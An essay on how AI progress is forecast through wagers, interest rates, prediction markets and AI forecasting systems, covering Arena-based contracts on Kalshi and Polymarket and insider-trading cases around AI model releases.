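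Caplan has made two longer bets on growth. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes one of them. In Caplan's account, Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects AI to change the economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for good or ill. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world's real output in some year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays $1,000. Output would quadruple in 20 years with growth averaging only 7.2% a year, so he could win without any year of explosive growth. Caplan will judge the bet himself and has promised to count production that official statistics miss, such as the output of AI systems building things in space.

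Caplan's other opponent is Matthew Barnett, who argues that an AI workforce could expand far faster than people can raise children. Barnett had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders, and Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of both. Caplan expects shortages, politics and building permits to hold growth back. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when permits take a decade, though Barnett needs a rise of only 30% to win.

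| Bettors, with the one expecting dramatic change first | Condition | Deadline | Stakes | Implied probability | Stakes rise with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v. Moll and Ho | US real GDP per head at least 15% above its earlier peak within a year | End of 2033 | $60,000 v. $240,000 | 20% | Consumer prices |
| Karnofsky v. Caplan | World output at least four times, or at most half, that of 2024 | End of 2044 | $1,000 v. $5,000 | 17% | Consumer prices |
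| Barnett v. Sanders | World output or energy use above 130% of its previous yearly peak | 1 January 2043 | $1,000 v. $4,000 | 20% | US share prices |
| Barnett v. Caplan | World output above 130% of its previous yearly peak | 1 January 2043 | $500 v. $2,000 | 20% | US share prices |

Three of the four wagers have 4:1 odds, although a 15% rise in the United States by 2033 and a 30% rise across the world by 2043 are very different events. The bettors may have picked a convenient ratio that suited both sides.

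### What a dollar is worth after explosive growth

The implied probability assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a bettor whether she wins or loses. Explosive growth could make her much richer, and an extra dollar would then matter less. Let v be the value of an extra dollar in the fast-growth world, compared with its value in an ordinary one. Someone who risks $1 to win $4 on fast growth breaks even when 4pv = 1 − p, or

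p = 1/(1 + 4v).

Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If fast growth would double Albanie's wealth, v is 0.5 and he needs a 33% chance of winning to break even, instead of 20%. If it would make him ten times richer, he needs 71%. If it would make him only 15% richer, he needs 22%. The correction is therefore small unless growth far exceeds what the bet requires.

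The same correction applies to Ho. He pays only if growth is fast, when he would miss the money less. If his wealth would double in that case, he could put the chance of fast growth as high as 33% and still want the bet. So when both sides expect fast growth to make them richer, 4:1 odds correspond to a probability above 20%. MacAskill's winnings, however, will go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, so for him v depends on how much a donation could still achieve once explosive growth had begun.

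But a dollar could also be worth more after explosive growth. If AI replaces most workers and the gains go to people who own capital, someone who lives on wages may need the money badly. If an extra dollar is worth twice as much to him in that world, he breaks even at 11%. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a household's wealth when AI arrives determines its share of AI labour, so people compete to accumulate wealth beforehand.

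Caplan and Barnett deal with the problem by holding their stakes in shares because, Caplan says, $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett turned out to be right. If a boom doubles both share prices and the winner's wealth, he receives twice as many dollars, each worth half as much to him, so the odds again imply a probability of 20%. A bet adjusted for consumer prices lacks this protection. But share prices may not keep pace with the economy, and rapid growth could even lower them by raising interest rates.

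### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

That link between growth and interest rates suggests another source of forecasts. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the bond market already puts a price on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Either belief, if enough people held it, would make lenders scarce and push up real interest rates. The usual formula is

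r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (including their risk of death), g is expected growth, and σ measures how much they want to even out their spending over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues put a well-known forecast of AI progress into their model, with a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, and assumed that it would bring either 30% growth or, with a 15% chance, extinction. The model gave a 30-year rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. A 50% chance by 2032 would have added 6.5 points. They concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" the shortest timelines. Even without transformative AI, the model's rate was more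 than a point above the actual rate, so their argument depends on the differences between scenarios rather than on the predicted rates themselves.

Chow and colleagues advise people who think the market is wrong to bet against government bonds or to borrow. If rates rose by three points, a fund of long-term bonds could lose about 60% of its value. But an investor who bets against bonds profits only if other people change their minds while money is still useful, and Chow and colleagues concede that AI might kill everyone before the market could correct itself. Borrowing doesn't depend on a correction, because the borrower spends the money now, as Yudkowsky could with Caplan's $100.

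*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) offers evidence from inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters across 89 countries that higher growth expectations raise long-term real interest rates. But all of this evidence comes from economies growing at ordinary rates, and 30% growth would be far outside that range.

Other economists doubt that AI would raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings new products that people badly want, for example, extra money could remain valuable even to the rich, and they would keep saving.

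How the gains from AI are distributed also affects interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a newer paper by Maresca, in which the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Maresca's 2025 model had predicted the opposite, with upward pressure on rates well before AI arrived. Chow and colleagues had considered inequality and thought its effect would be limited, because rich investors have the most influence on prices and would want to save less. The disagreement depends largely on whether the people who buy safe bonds are the ones who expect to gain from AI.

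The July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tracks US government bond yields, the returns that buyers earn at current prices, before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for general AI earlier.

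Yields fell around AI releases, although good news about AI should push them up if AI progress raises growth or the risk of extinction. In the simplest model, the fall means that a typical release either lowered investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or cut the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for investors to expect slower growth after learning that AI was improving faster. Andrews and Farboodi found the same pattern after dropping any three releases, and they controlled for other economic news, but 30 dates within three years is a small sample.

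Several explanations fit the result. In Maresca's model, good news about AI can raise growth and lower yields at once. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether falling yields mean lower expected growth. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, they propose that AI would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle the matter. The type of model also seems to matter. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

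Investment figures suggest that some people with money at stake do expect rapid growth. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer high expected growth, with wide uncertainty, from large US technology firms' spending on AI. Bond yields and spending plans depend on many things besides AI, and neither specifies an event or a deadline, so nobody can score them as forecasts the way MacAskill and Moll will be able to score their bet in 2034.

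## What experiments and large samples show about markets in general

Only a few dozen of the markets on Kalshi and Polymarket concern AI, according to Asterisk, so most evidence on the accuracy of market prices comes from other subjects, such as football, foreign affairs and psychology. The best evidence comes from studies that compare a market with another forecasting method on the same questions, so that a difference in scores can't be due to one having easier questions.

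### Real money and play money

Traders on Kalshi risk cash, while traders on Manifold risk only points. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) tested whether this difference affects accuracy. In autumn 2003, the researchers recorded prices for 208 American football games on two exchanges. People bet cash on TradeSports and points on NewsFutures, where the richest players could spend their points on a few prizes. For each game, the researchers used the price of the last trade before noon on game day. The average game had about 100 traders on NewsFutures, and the average contract on TradeSports attracted $7,530 in trades.

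TradeSports and NewsFutures were about equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.219 and 0.218. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. After 14 weeks NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th, while the average of all the contestants' forecasts ranked 39th.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Cash gives traders a better reason to do research, but it also gives more influence to people who are rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting. On NewsFutures, the only way to get rich was to forecast well. They didn't test this explanation, and Servan-Schreiber was the chief executive of NewsFutures, which sold prediction market software.

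Prices on the two exchanges differed by only 3.4 points on average, so neither could have been much more accurate than the other. Newspapers and bookmakers also publish a great deal about football, so an unpaid trader can form a good estimate with little effort. A question about AI may require days of reading, and this experiment didn't test whether people would do that for points.

### Markets and polls

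In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a four-year forecasting tournament. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, used it to run experiments on its volunteers. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compares markets with polls over two seasons, using forecasts by more than 2,400 people on 261 events.

According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the researchers randomly assigned each person to a market, a poll answered alone, or a poll answered in teams of up to 15. They excluded superforecasters. Traders competed on earnings, and people in the polls on Brier scores.

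In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. Their lead was greatest at the start of long-running questions. Participants were randomly assigned, so the lead wasn't due to the traders being worse forecasters to begin with. But the winning method combined teamwork with statistics, so the result doesn't show which of the two produced the lead.

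Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, collected market and poll forecasts from the same people, whereas earlier comparisons had usually used different groups. *Prediction Without Markets*, an earlier comparison by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, found that betting markets had only a tiny edge over opinion polls across thousands of football games. But Dana and colleagues point out that football fans regularly see the betting odds, so their opinions may just repeat the market.

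Dana and colleagues had 535 volunteers trade on 113 questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal before 2014. Traders had to estimate the probability of the event before placing any order. They competed for a place on the leaderboard and a chance to become superforecasters, but their pay didn't depend on their results. The table gives the accuracy of the prices and of several ways to combine the stated estimates. Each row that begins with "Also" adds a step to the row above it. The scores are half the published ones because those use Brier's original scale.

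| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Average of the most recent fifth of beliefs | 0.125 |
| Also weighted by each person's record | 0.109 |
| Also pushed away from 50% | 0.105 |
| Midpoint of the market price and the row above | 0.105 |

The final step replaces an average belief p with

p²/(p² + (1 − p)²),

which turns 70% into 84%. This helps because each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows, so their average stays too close to 50%. The same step did not improve the market prices. Dana and colleagues had fixed their formula in advance, using data from earlier years.

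The gap between 0.114 and 0.105 could be due to chance (p = 0.15). But the midpoint of price and belief beat the price alone on 85% of the questions, and its better score is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). So the traders knew things that their trading had not put into the price.

Prices did best near the end of a question. In Dana and colleagues' statistical model, a market with no gap between bid and ask is more accurate than the combined beliefs for about the last three months before resolution, and less accurate before that. With a ten-cent gap, the market is more accurate only for about the last seven weeks. Early prices were also too high. In the first half of the time a question was open, events priced between 41 and 50 cents happened only about a quarter of the time. Many AI questions are about whether something will happen before a date some years away, and few people trade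 them. Prices did worst under these conditions in this experiment.

The experiment is also relevant to Smith's claim that bets do not necessarily reveal beliefs. In 16% of orders, the trader would lose on average if the probability she had just stated were correct, as when someone who puts an event at 45% offers to buy a contract on it for 65 cents. Some of these traders were closing an earlier bet, perhaps to secure a gain, but the figure was still 13% among orders that opened a new bet. The traders had no money at risk and may have been careless, but they also had no obvious reason to lie.

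In *Crowd prediction systems* (2024), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues examined whether accuracy depends more on who forecasts or on how their forecasts are combined. They compared small groups of superforecasters with groups of ordinary forecasters about three times as large, using both markets and team polls. The superforecasters were more accurate under either system. Markets and polls were about equally accurate, and differed much less than the two groups did.

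A related experiment, with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, compared Hanson's automated market maker with markets where each trader needs another trader to take the other side. The automated version was more accurate, especially where few people traded. An AI question on Manifold with a dozen traders may therefore lose less accuracy from having so few traders than it would on an ordinary exchange.

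Atanasov and colleagues also found that a trader's earnings in one season predicted results in the next less reliably than a poll forecaster's Brier score did. One large bet can account for most of a trader's profit, while a single question has little effect on an average Brier score. A single bet can distort the record even more when someone has made only three private wagers.

### Scientists who bet on replications

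The closest test of Hanson's proposal that scientists bet on disputed questions came in psychology and economics. Between 2012 and about 2018, large projects repeated published experiments with new participants to see whether the original effects would reappear. In *Predicting replicability* (2021), Gordon, Viganola and colleagues pooled data on 103 findings from four projects in which researchers had forecast the results beforehand.

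The forecasters were mostly academics recruited through blogs, mailing lists and Twitter. They first answered a survey on how likely each finding was to replicate, then received tokens to trade in a market that stayed open for 10 to 14 days. An automated market maker of Hanson's type set the prices. A contract paid one token if the finding replicated, and the organisers converted tokens into money at the end. Traders could read the original paper and the plan for the new experiment. In most of the projects, a finding counted as replicated if the new experiment produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

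Anna Dreber and colleagues ran the markets for the first project in the table, one batch in 2012 and another in 2014. Gordon and colleagues count a market price or an average survey answer of at least 50% as a forecast that the finding would replicate. They include survey answers only from people who also traded, so the last two columns cover the same researchers.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Market right | Survey right |
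|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |

Researchers clearly had some ability to predict which results in their field would replicate. The market correctly predicted 73% of the 103 outcomes, and the survey 66%. Giving the same answer for every finding would have been right about half the time, since about half of them replicated.

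The market's lead over the survey amounts to about seven findings, all from the two psychology projects. In every disagreement but one, the price was below 50% and the survey average above it. So the market did better because its traders were more willing to bet against a published result than the average survey answer suggested. When measured without a 50% cut-off, the two methods were almost equal. Prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, and survey answers had one of 0.56.

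Later work on replication is consistent with this. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* reports that market and survey forecasts correlated at 0.935 in a programme run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. In repliCATS, another large project, participants assess findings in structured rounds. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a 2023 review, puts the accuracy of such forecasting projects at 61% to 86% and adds that even lay people seem to do better than chance.

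A hit rate ignores how confident each forecast was, and the market prices were too high on average. They implied that 63% of findings would replicate, 14 percentage points more than did, and a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The survey average was almost as high, at 61%, so trading did not correct the researchers' optimism.

Some of that optimism may have been reasonable. Published effects tend to be exaggerated, so a new experiment designed to detect an effect of the published size can miss a real but smaller one. The project on *Science* and *Nature* papers used larger samples to avoid this, and its average price was within two points of the actual replication rate. But Many Labs 2 also had very large samples, and its prices were 18 points too high. Its much stricter test of significance may explain part of the gap.

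These markets come closer than any others to AI researchers betting on AI research, and they suggest that such bets would be informative. But they had advantages that few bets on AI share. Someone had already agreed to run every experiment, the result was due soon, and a sponsor paid the traders. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* (2009) explains why most scientific questions are less suitable. Markets work best when someone can judge a contract objectively at a set time, but scientists usually accept or reject a hypothesis gradually, with no single event that settles it. One solution is to bet on the result of a specified experiment, as in the rewritten claim about AI and doctors.

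The organisers also chose the findings by fixed rules before anyone forecast them, whereas private bettors choose their own subjects because they disagree about them. If bettors disagree most about the hardest questions, their hit rate could be well below 73% even if they know as much as these researchers did. It could be higher than 73% if they bet only when they are sure of winning.

### Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket

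The experiments used volunteers and small sums. For markets with millions of dollars at stake, we have to rely on observed prices, without a control group. An article in Asterisk started with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026, and removed sport, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment and other categories that its author considered useless. That left 13,500, from which AI tools helped pick out 6,797 that might be useful to someone other than a bettor, and 5,703 of those had resolved.

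The author runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and whose software did the sorting. This creates a commercial interest in finding that markets have stopped improving, although the essay describes its author as a long-standing supporter of them.

Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, those with heavier trading were more accurate. Shorter markets showed no statistically significant relationship between trading volume and accuracy. Asterisk suggests that the busiest short markets may attract people who bet for entertainment, or that a few people may place most of the money. The second explanation is plausible, since even in Dana and colleagues' market, the ten most active of 535 traders placed a third of all orders. The result for long markets doesn't prove that more money improves accuracy, because people may trade more on questions about which more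 is known.

Accuracy improved until early 2025 and has not improved since. Trading in the useful markets stopped growing at about the same time. Monthly volume peaked at $534 million around the 2024 US election and was about $466 million in early 2026, while volume in the median market fell from $81,000 to $42,000. Most of the new money on both exchanges went into other kinds of betting. Asterisk compared similar markets on the same exchange over time to hold question difficulty constant, but this matching is imperfect.

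Asterisk couldn't determine whether Kalshi and Polymarket are more accurate than Manifold or Metaculus, because the sites had too few questions in common. The exchanges' claims to superior accuracy therefore remain unproven, and this sample gives no reason to trust an AI contract on Kalshi more than one on Manifold.

Thinly traded markets can be badly wrong when events move fast. In 2021 Kalshi offered weekly contracts on COVID-19 that attracted an average of $8,000 each. One was on whether Germany would exceed 35,000 cases in a week in late December. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved Yes. Asterisk reports several big misses in this small group of markets, which are harder to attribute to chance than a single miss would be. A surprise release by an AI company could make the price of a thinly traded AI contract wrong in the same way.

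### Overpriced long shots

Bettors often pay too much for unlikely events and too little for likely ones, a pattern called the favourite–long-shot bias. Page and Clemen found this pattern in Intrade prices and linked it to the cost of tying up money.

A "Yes" contract that costs 5 cents and has a 3% chance of paying $1 in a year loses its buyer 40% of her money on average. A trader who knows the true chance can buy "No" for 95 cents, which is worth 97 cents on average, so his expected return is about 2%. If a savings account pays 4%, he has no reason to correct the price. People who like long shots can therefore keep the price at 5 cents even though every informed trader knows it is too high.

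The football prices in Servan-Schreiber and colleagues' study showed no obvious bias of this kind. Even very high and very low prices matched how often teams won, although few games had such uneven odds. This fits the explanation, because a football bet pays out the same day, so bettors lose no interest on their money.

Overpricing unlikely events barely changes a market's average accuracy score. A forecast of 5% for events that happen 3% of the time adds only 0.02², or 0.0004, to the expected Brier score, yet it overstates the risk by two-thirds. A market could thus have an excellent Brier score overall and still be a poor guide to rare events. Many of the AI outcomes that people worry about most are unlikely within any given year, so a contract price of 5 cents on one of them is mainly evidence that the chance is low.

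### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast many of the same questions as people. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 language models summaries of recent news and asked them to forecast 464 questions from Metaculus. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 on the main set of 334 questions. Metaculus had paid people with strong forecasting records to forecast some of the same questions, and these experts were significantly more accurate than the models. Lu estimated that if models kept improving at a steady rate, they would match such experts before May 2027.

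By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that several models were already at that level. ForecastBench, which the institute runs, has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a forecasting project at RAND, a research organisation.

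The leading system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't establish it, because a small sample of questions could hide a real difference. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

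Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has as much at stake as the AI firms do. Its main objection is that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered a single set of questions, largely alone and with little chance to update. The models have kept improving and have answered newer questions, so the institute has to estimate statistically how superforecasters and models would compare on the same questions.

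This objection is strong. The institute itself says its estimate grows less reliable with time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. The Good Judgment Project's experiments also support the company's point about teams, since *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found that team polls were the most accurate method when good statistics were used to combine the forecasts. ForecastBench may show that AI systems match superforecasters who work alone, but it can't show that they match superforecasters who work in teams.

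Good Judgment also asks whether the systems forecast independently. In earlier results from the institute, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment describes a similar problem in a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions. The AI system did as well as the market, but its written explanations cited market prices as a main source. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut came, but one success can't show that 100% was the better forecast.

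Copying a good market price is a sensible way to forecast, but an AI forecast made this way adds little to the price. A high score on market questions is then also a poor guide to how well the system would forecast a new question about AI, which may have no price to copy.

Some AI systems trade on prediction markets themselves. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that the founder of the company Preseen told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes him but gives no audited accounts. Founders whose systems lost money also had less reason to tell him, which is a clear selection effect. The founder said he couldn't repeat the gains because his AI had already made the easy profits and similar systems were now competing for the rest. If he is right, some Kalshi prices were badly wrong,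 and AI traders like his are correcting them.

Contests between people and machines offer a more open test. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. A win in one Cup is weak evidence of which side forecasts better, because the Cup has only about fifty questions. Lu cites a calculation that in a contest of that length, a perfect forecaster would lose 24% of the time to a rival whose forecasts contained moderate random error.

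It is also unclear how far the systems can improve. Alexander quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. If so, accuracy should level off near that of the best human teams. Alexander expects an answer within the next year or two.

Even then, success with elections and interest rates might not carry over to the future of AI. Alexander asked two systems for the chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are spending heavily on getting such a treaty, decided that the question was too unlike the ones the systems had forecast well. That is a fair reason for doubt, though it would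 apply to nearly any unwelcome forecast about AI. He admits that it looks bad to reject the first one that challenged his views.

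## Real-money markets on AI models, and traders with inside knowledge

Kalshi and Polymarket list narrower questions about AI than the treaty question Alexander put to his two systems. People can bet on which company or model will lead a public ranking on a given date, when a company will release a model, and whether any model will reach a certain score. Many of these questions settle within weeks, and some traders may already know the answer.

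### What traders can bet on

Polymarket's contract on whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 by 30 November 2025 drew 3,568 traders and $6 million in trades, according to Struct, a site that displays activity on Polymarket. An open beta or a public waiting list counted as a release, but a private test did not. Google's announcements were the main evidence for settling the contract. Traders had almost no doubt about the result by the last recorded trades, when "Yes" sold for 99.9 cents and one trader sold more than 5,000 "No" contracts for about $5 in total.

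Traders also bet on which company will have the top model at the end of a month. According to Mousterou (2025), Polymarket's traders on 3 January 2025 gave Google's Gemini an 83% chance of leading on 31 January and ChatGPT a 13% chance. In mid-2026 they gave Anthropic a 92% chance of having the best model at the end of June, and had traded $1.95 million on that contract alone.

A third type of contract depends on a model's score. In 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether a Gemini 3 model would score at least 1500 on Arena by the end of the year. It drew 821 traders and $485,000, according to Struct. One of the thresholds for 2026 is 1650. In a price snapshot on Accrue, a site that reproduces Polymarket's contracts, "Yes" cost 11 cents and "No" cost 90 cents, which implies a 10% to 11% chance of reaching that score.

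### How Arena picks a winner

A visitor to Arena types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote and ignores any vote that comes later, as Contrary Research explains. Arena turns the votes into scores on a scale like the one for chess ratings. On that scale, if one model leads another by d points, the chance that a voter prefers the leader is

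1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Leaving ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes, and one with a 10-point lead 51.4%.

Under *TOPMODEL*, Kalshi's terms for its contract on the top AI model, the winner is the model ranked first by "Rank (UB)" at 10 a.m. New York time. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that beat it by more than the margin of error, so several models can share first place. Kalshi breaks such ties by highest score, then most votes, then earliest release date. The model with the highest score always ranks first, so in practice the contract pays out on the highest score, even when the lead is within the margin of error.

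Arena also has a style control setting, which adjusts scores for the length and formatting of answers. A model can lead with the setting on and trail with it off. The contracts differ on whether the setting is on and on other details, according to DeFi Rate, the rules in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, and Struct's *Will any other model be the top AI model on April 24*.

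| Contract date | Exchange | Time of check (New York) | Ranked by | Style control | First tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Polymarket | Noon | Arena score | On | Alphabetical order |
| 24 April 2026 | Polymarket | Noon | Arena score | On | Alphabetical order |
| 31 December 2026 | Polymarket | Noon | Rank | Off | Arena score |
| 31 December 2026 | Kalshi | 10 a.m. | Rank (UB) | Off | Arena score |

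The two-hour difference on 31 December 2026 could matter to a trader who sees different prices on the two exchanges and buys "Yes" on Google's model at Kalshi and "No" at Polymarket, expecting one bet to pay. If Google takes the lead between 10 a.m. and noon, she loses both.

For a weekly contract described in Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?*, Polymarket added no models after trading opened and counted any unlisted model as "Other". A trader who correctly expected a company's surprise release to take first place would have lost money by betting on that company's existing model.

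### Whether the prices help anyone decide

An article in Asterisk counted about $25 million in trades on which laboratory would have the top model on certain dates. Its author doubted that a company choosing a supplier, or a policymaker choosing a rule for AI, would learn much from the prices. He objected that Kalshi's weekly contracts cover too short a period to inform any decision and that they rely on Arena's votes, which he considered a poor measure of quality.

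The first complaint is right about the weekly contracts. Polymarket's contract for 24 April 2026 attracted only 35 traders and $1,182. But both exchanges also list contracts that run for months, such as those for December 2026, though few people trade some of them. A snapshot in Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* shows that Polymarket's five contracts on the highest Arena score of 2026 had attracted $95,000 in total and $38 in the previous day. A company planning a year ahead would have had a price, but few people had checked it.

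The second complaint is stronger. A company choosing a model needs to know what it costs, how often it fails and how well it does the company's own work. A top-model contract can settle on a one-point lead, which means voters would prefer the leader 50.1% of the time. A 92% price on Anthropic doesn't show how large its lead is likely to be. But exchanges need a number that anyone can check to settle a contract, and Arena publishes one. Voters' preferences also matter to a company building a chatbot for the public.

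Both complaints mostly don't apply to release-date contracts. Whether people can use Gemini 3.0 is a clear-cut question, and a software developer who plans to build on it has a reason to care whether it arrives in November or January. The one Gemini contract drew almost a quarter as much trading as Asterisk counted for all its top-model questions.

Asterisk does not report how well calibrated AI contracts are as a class, and the few dozen it found would be too small a sample to tell. If 30 independent contracts all traded at 80 cents and the prices were perfectly calibrated, we would expect 24 to pay out, but about a quarter of the time fewer than 22 or more than 26 would.

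AI contracts are also far from independent. The January 2025 prices covered six outcomes, only one of which could happen, so an analyst who counted them as six forecasts would be scoring one event six times. If Gemini led on the day, their average Brier score would be 0.008, which looks excellent. If ChatGPT led, it would be 0.24. Good scores would also be easy to earn in months when the leader was far ahead and no rival was about to release a model.

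### Trades shortly before a release

In early December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The Deep View's *Prediction markets: Google to win 2026 AI race* doubted that anything improper had happened, arguing that someone with access to OpenAI's plans was unlikely to risk a job at such a valuable company for a few thousand dollars.

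Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff in early 2026 that the company had fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes her message from a report in Wired. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades, so we don't know whether any of the bets were on an unreleased model.

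Outside analysts have searched Polymarket's public trading records for more cases. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 and its video generator Sora. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* summarises one instance, in which 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser.

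A search of old trades for new accounts that won will also find some that were just lucky. Luck is a less likely explanation when thirteen win at once, but one person can open several accounts, and a rumour can reach many people on the same day. The pattern therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that OpenAI's staff were involved.

The best-documented case at an AI company involves bets on Google search rankings rather than AI models. In May 2026 US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering. They allege that he used confidential Google data to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket between 15 October and 4 December 2025, and made about $1.2 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. He bet on which people would top Google's list of the year's most popular searches,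 according to WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data* (2026). Google said he had used a tool available to all its employees. If so, a contract about a large company may have tens of thousands of possible insiders.

Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the charges. They argue that his wagers were ordinary bets, not "swaps", the kind of financial contract that US commodities law covers. They also say that the United States has no authority over an Italian living in Zurich who bets on a foreign exchange. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) cites a regulation expert who expects the question of whether such wagers are swaps to reach the Supreme Court.

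### What the rules forbid

To prove insider trading, the CFTC has to show that a trader knowingly used or passed on important non-public information in breach of a duty of trust to its source, according to Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026). US law does not ban trading on superior knowledge alone. An OpenAI engineer who bets on a launch date she learned at work breaches such a duty, but a stranger who works out the date from public web pages does not. It is less clear how the test would apply if OpenAI bet on its own launch date, since the company would not be betraying anyone's confidence. Other rules on fraud and manipulation might still prohibit the bet.

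Regulators and exchanges took a stricter approach to insider trading in 2026. In February, Kalshi fined a video editor $20,000 and suspended him for two years. He had bet about $4,000, with near-perfect success, on contracts about videos by his employer, the YouTube star MrBeast, according to Fortune (2026). That month, the CFTC's enforcement division warned that it would pursue similar cases itself. Its advisory listed practices that are already illegal, including misuse of confidential information, prearranged trades and manipulation, according to the law firm Willkie. In March, the CFTC issued guidance that reminded exchanges and traders of their existing duties but added no new ones, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. A rule that the CFTC proposed in June would make the risk of leaks by insiders one factor in judging a contract,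 according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

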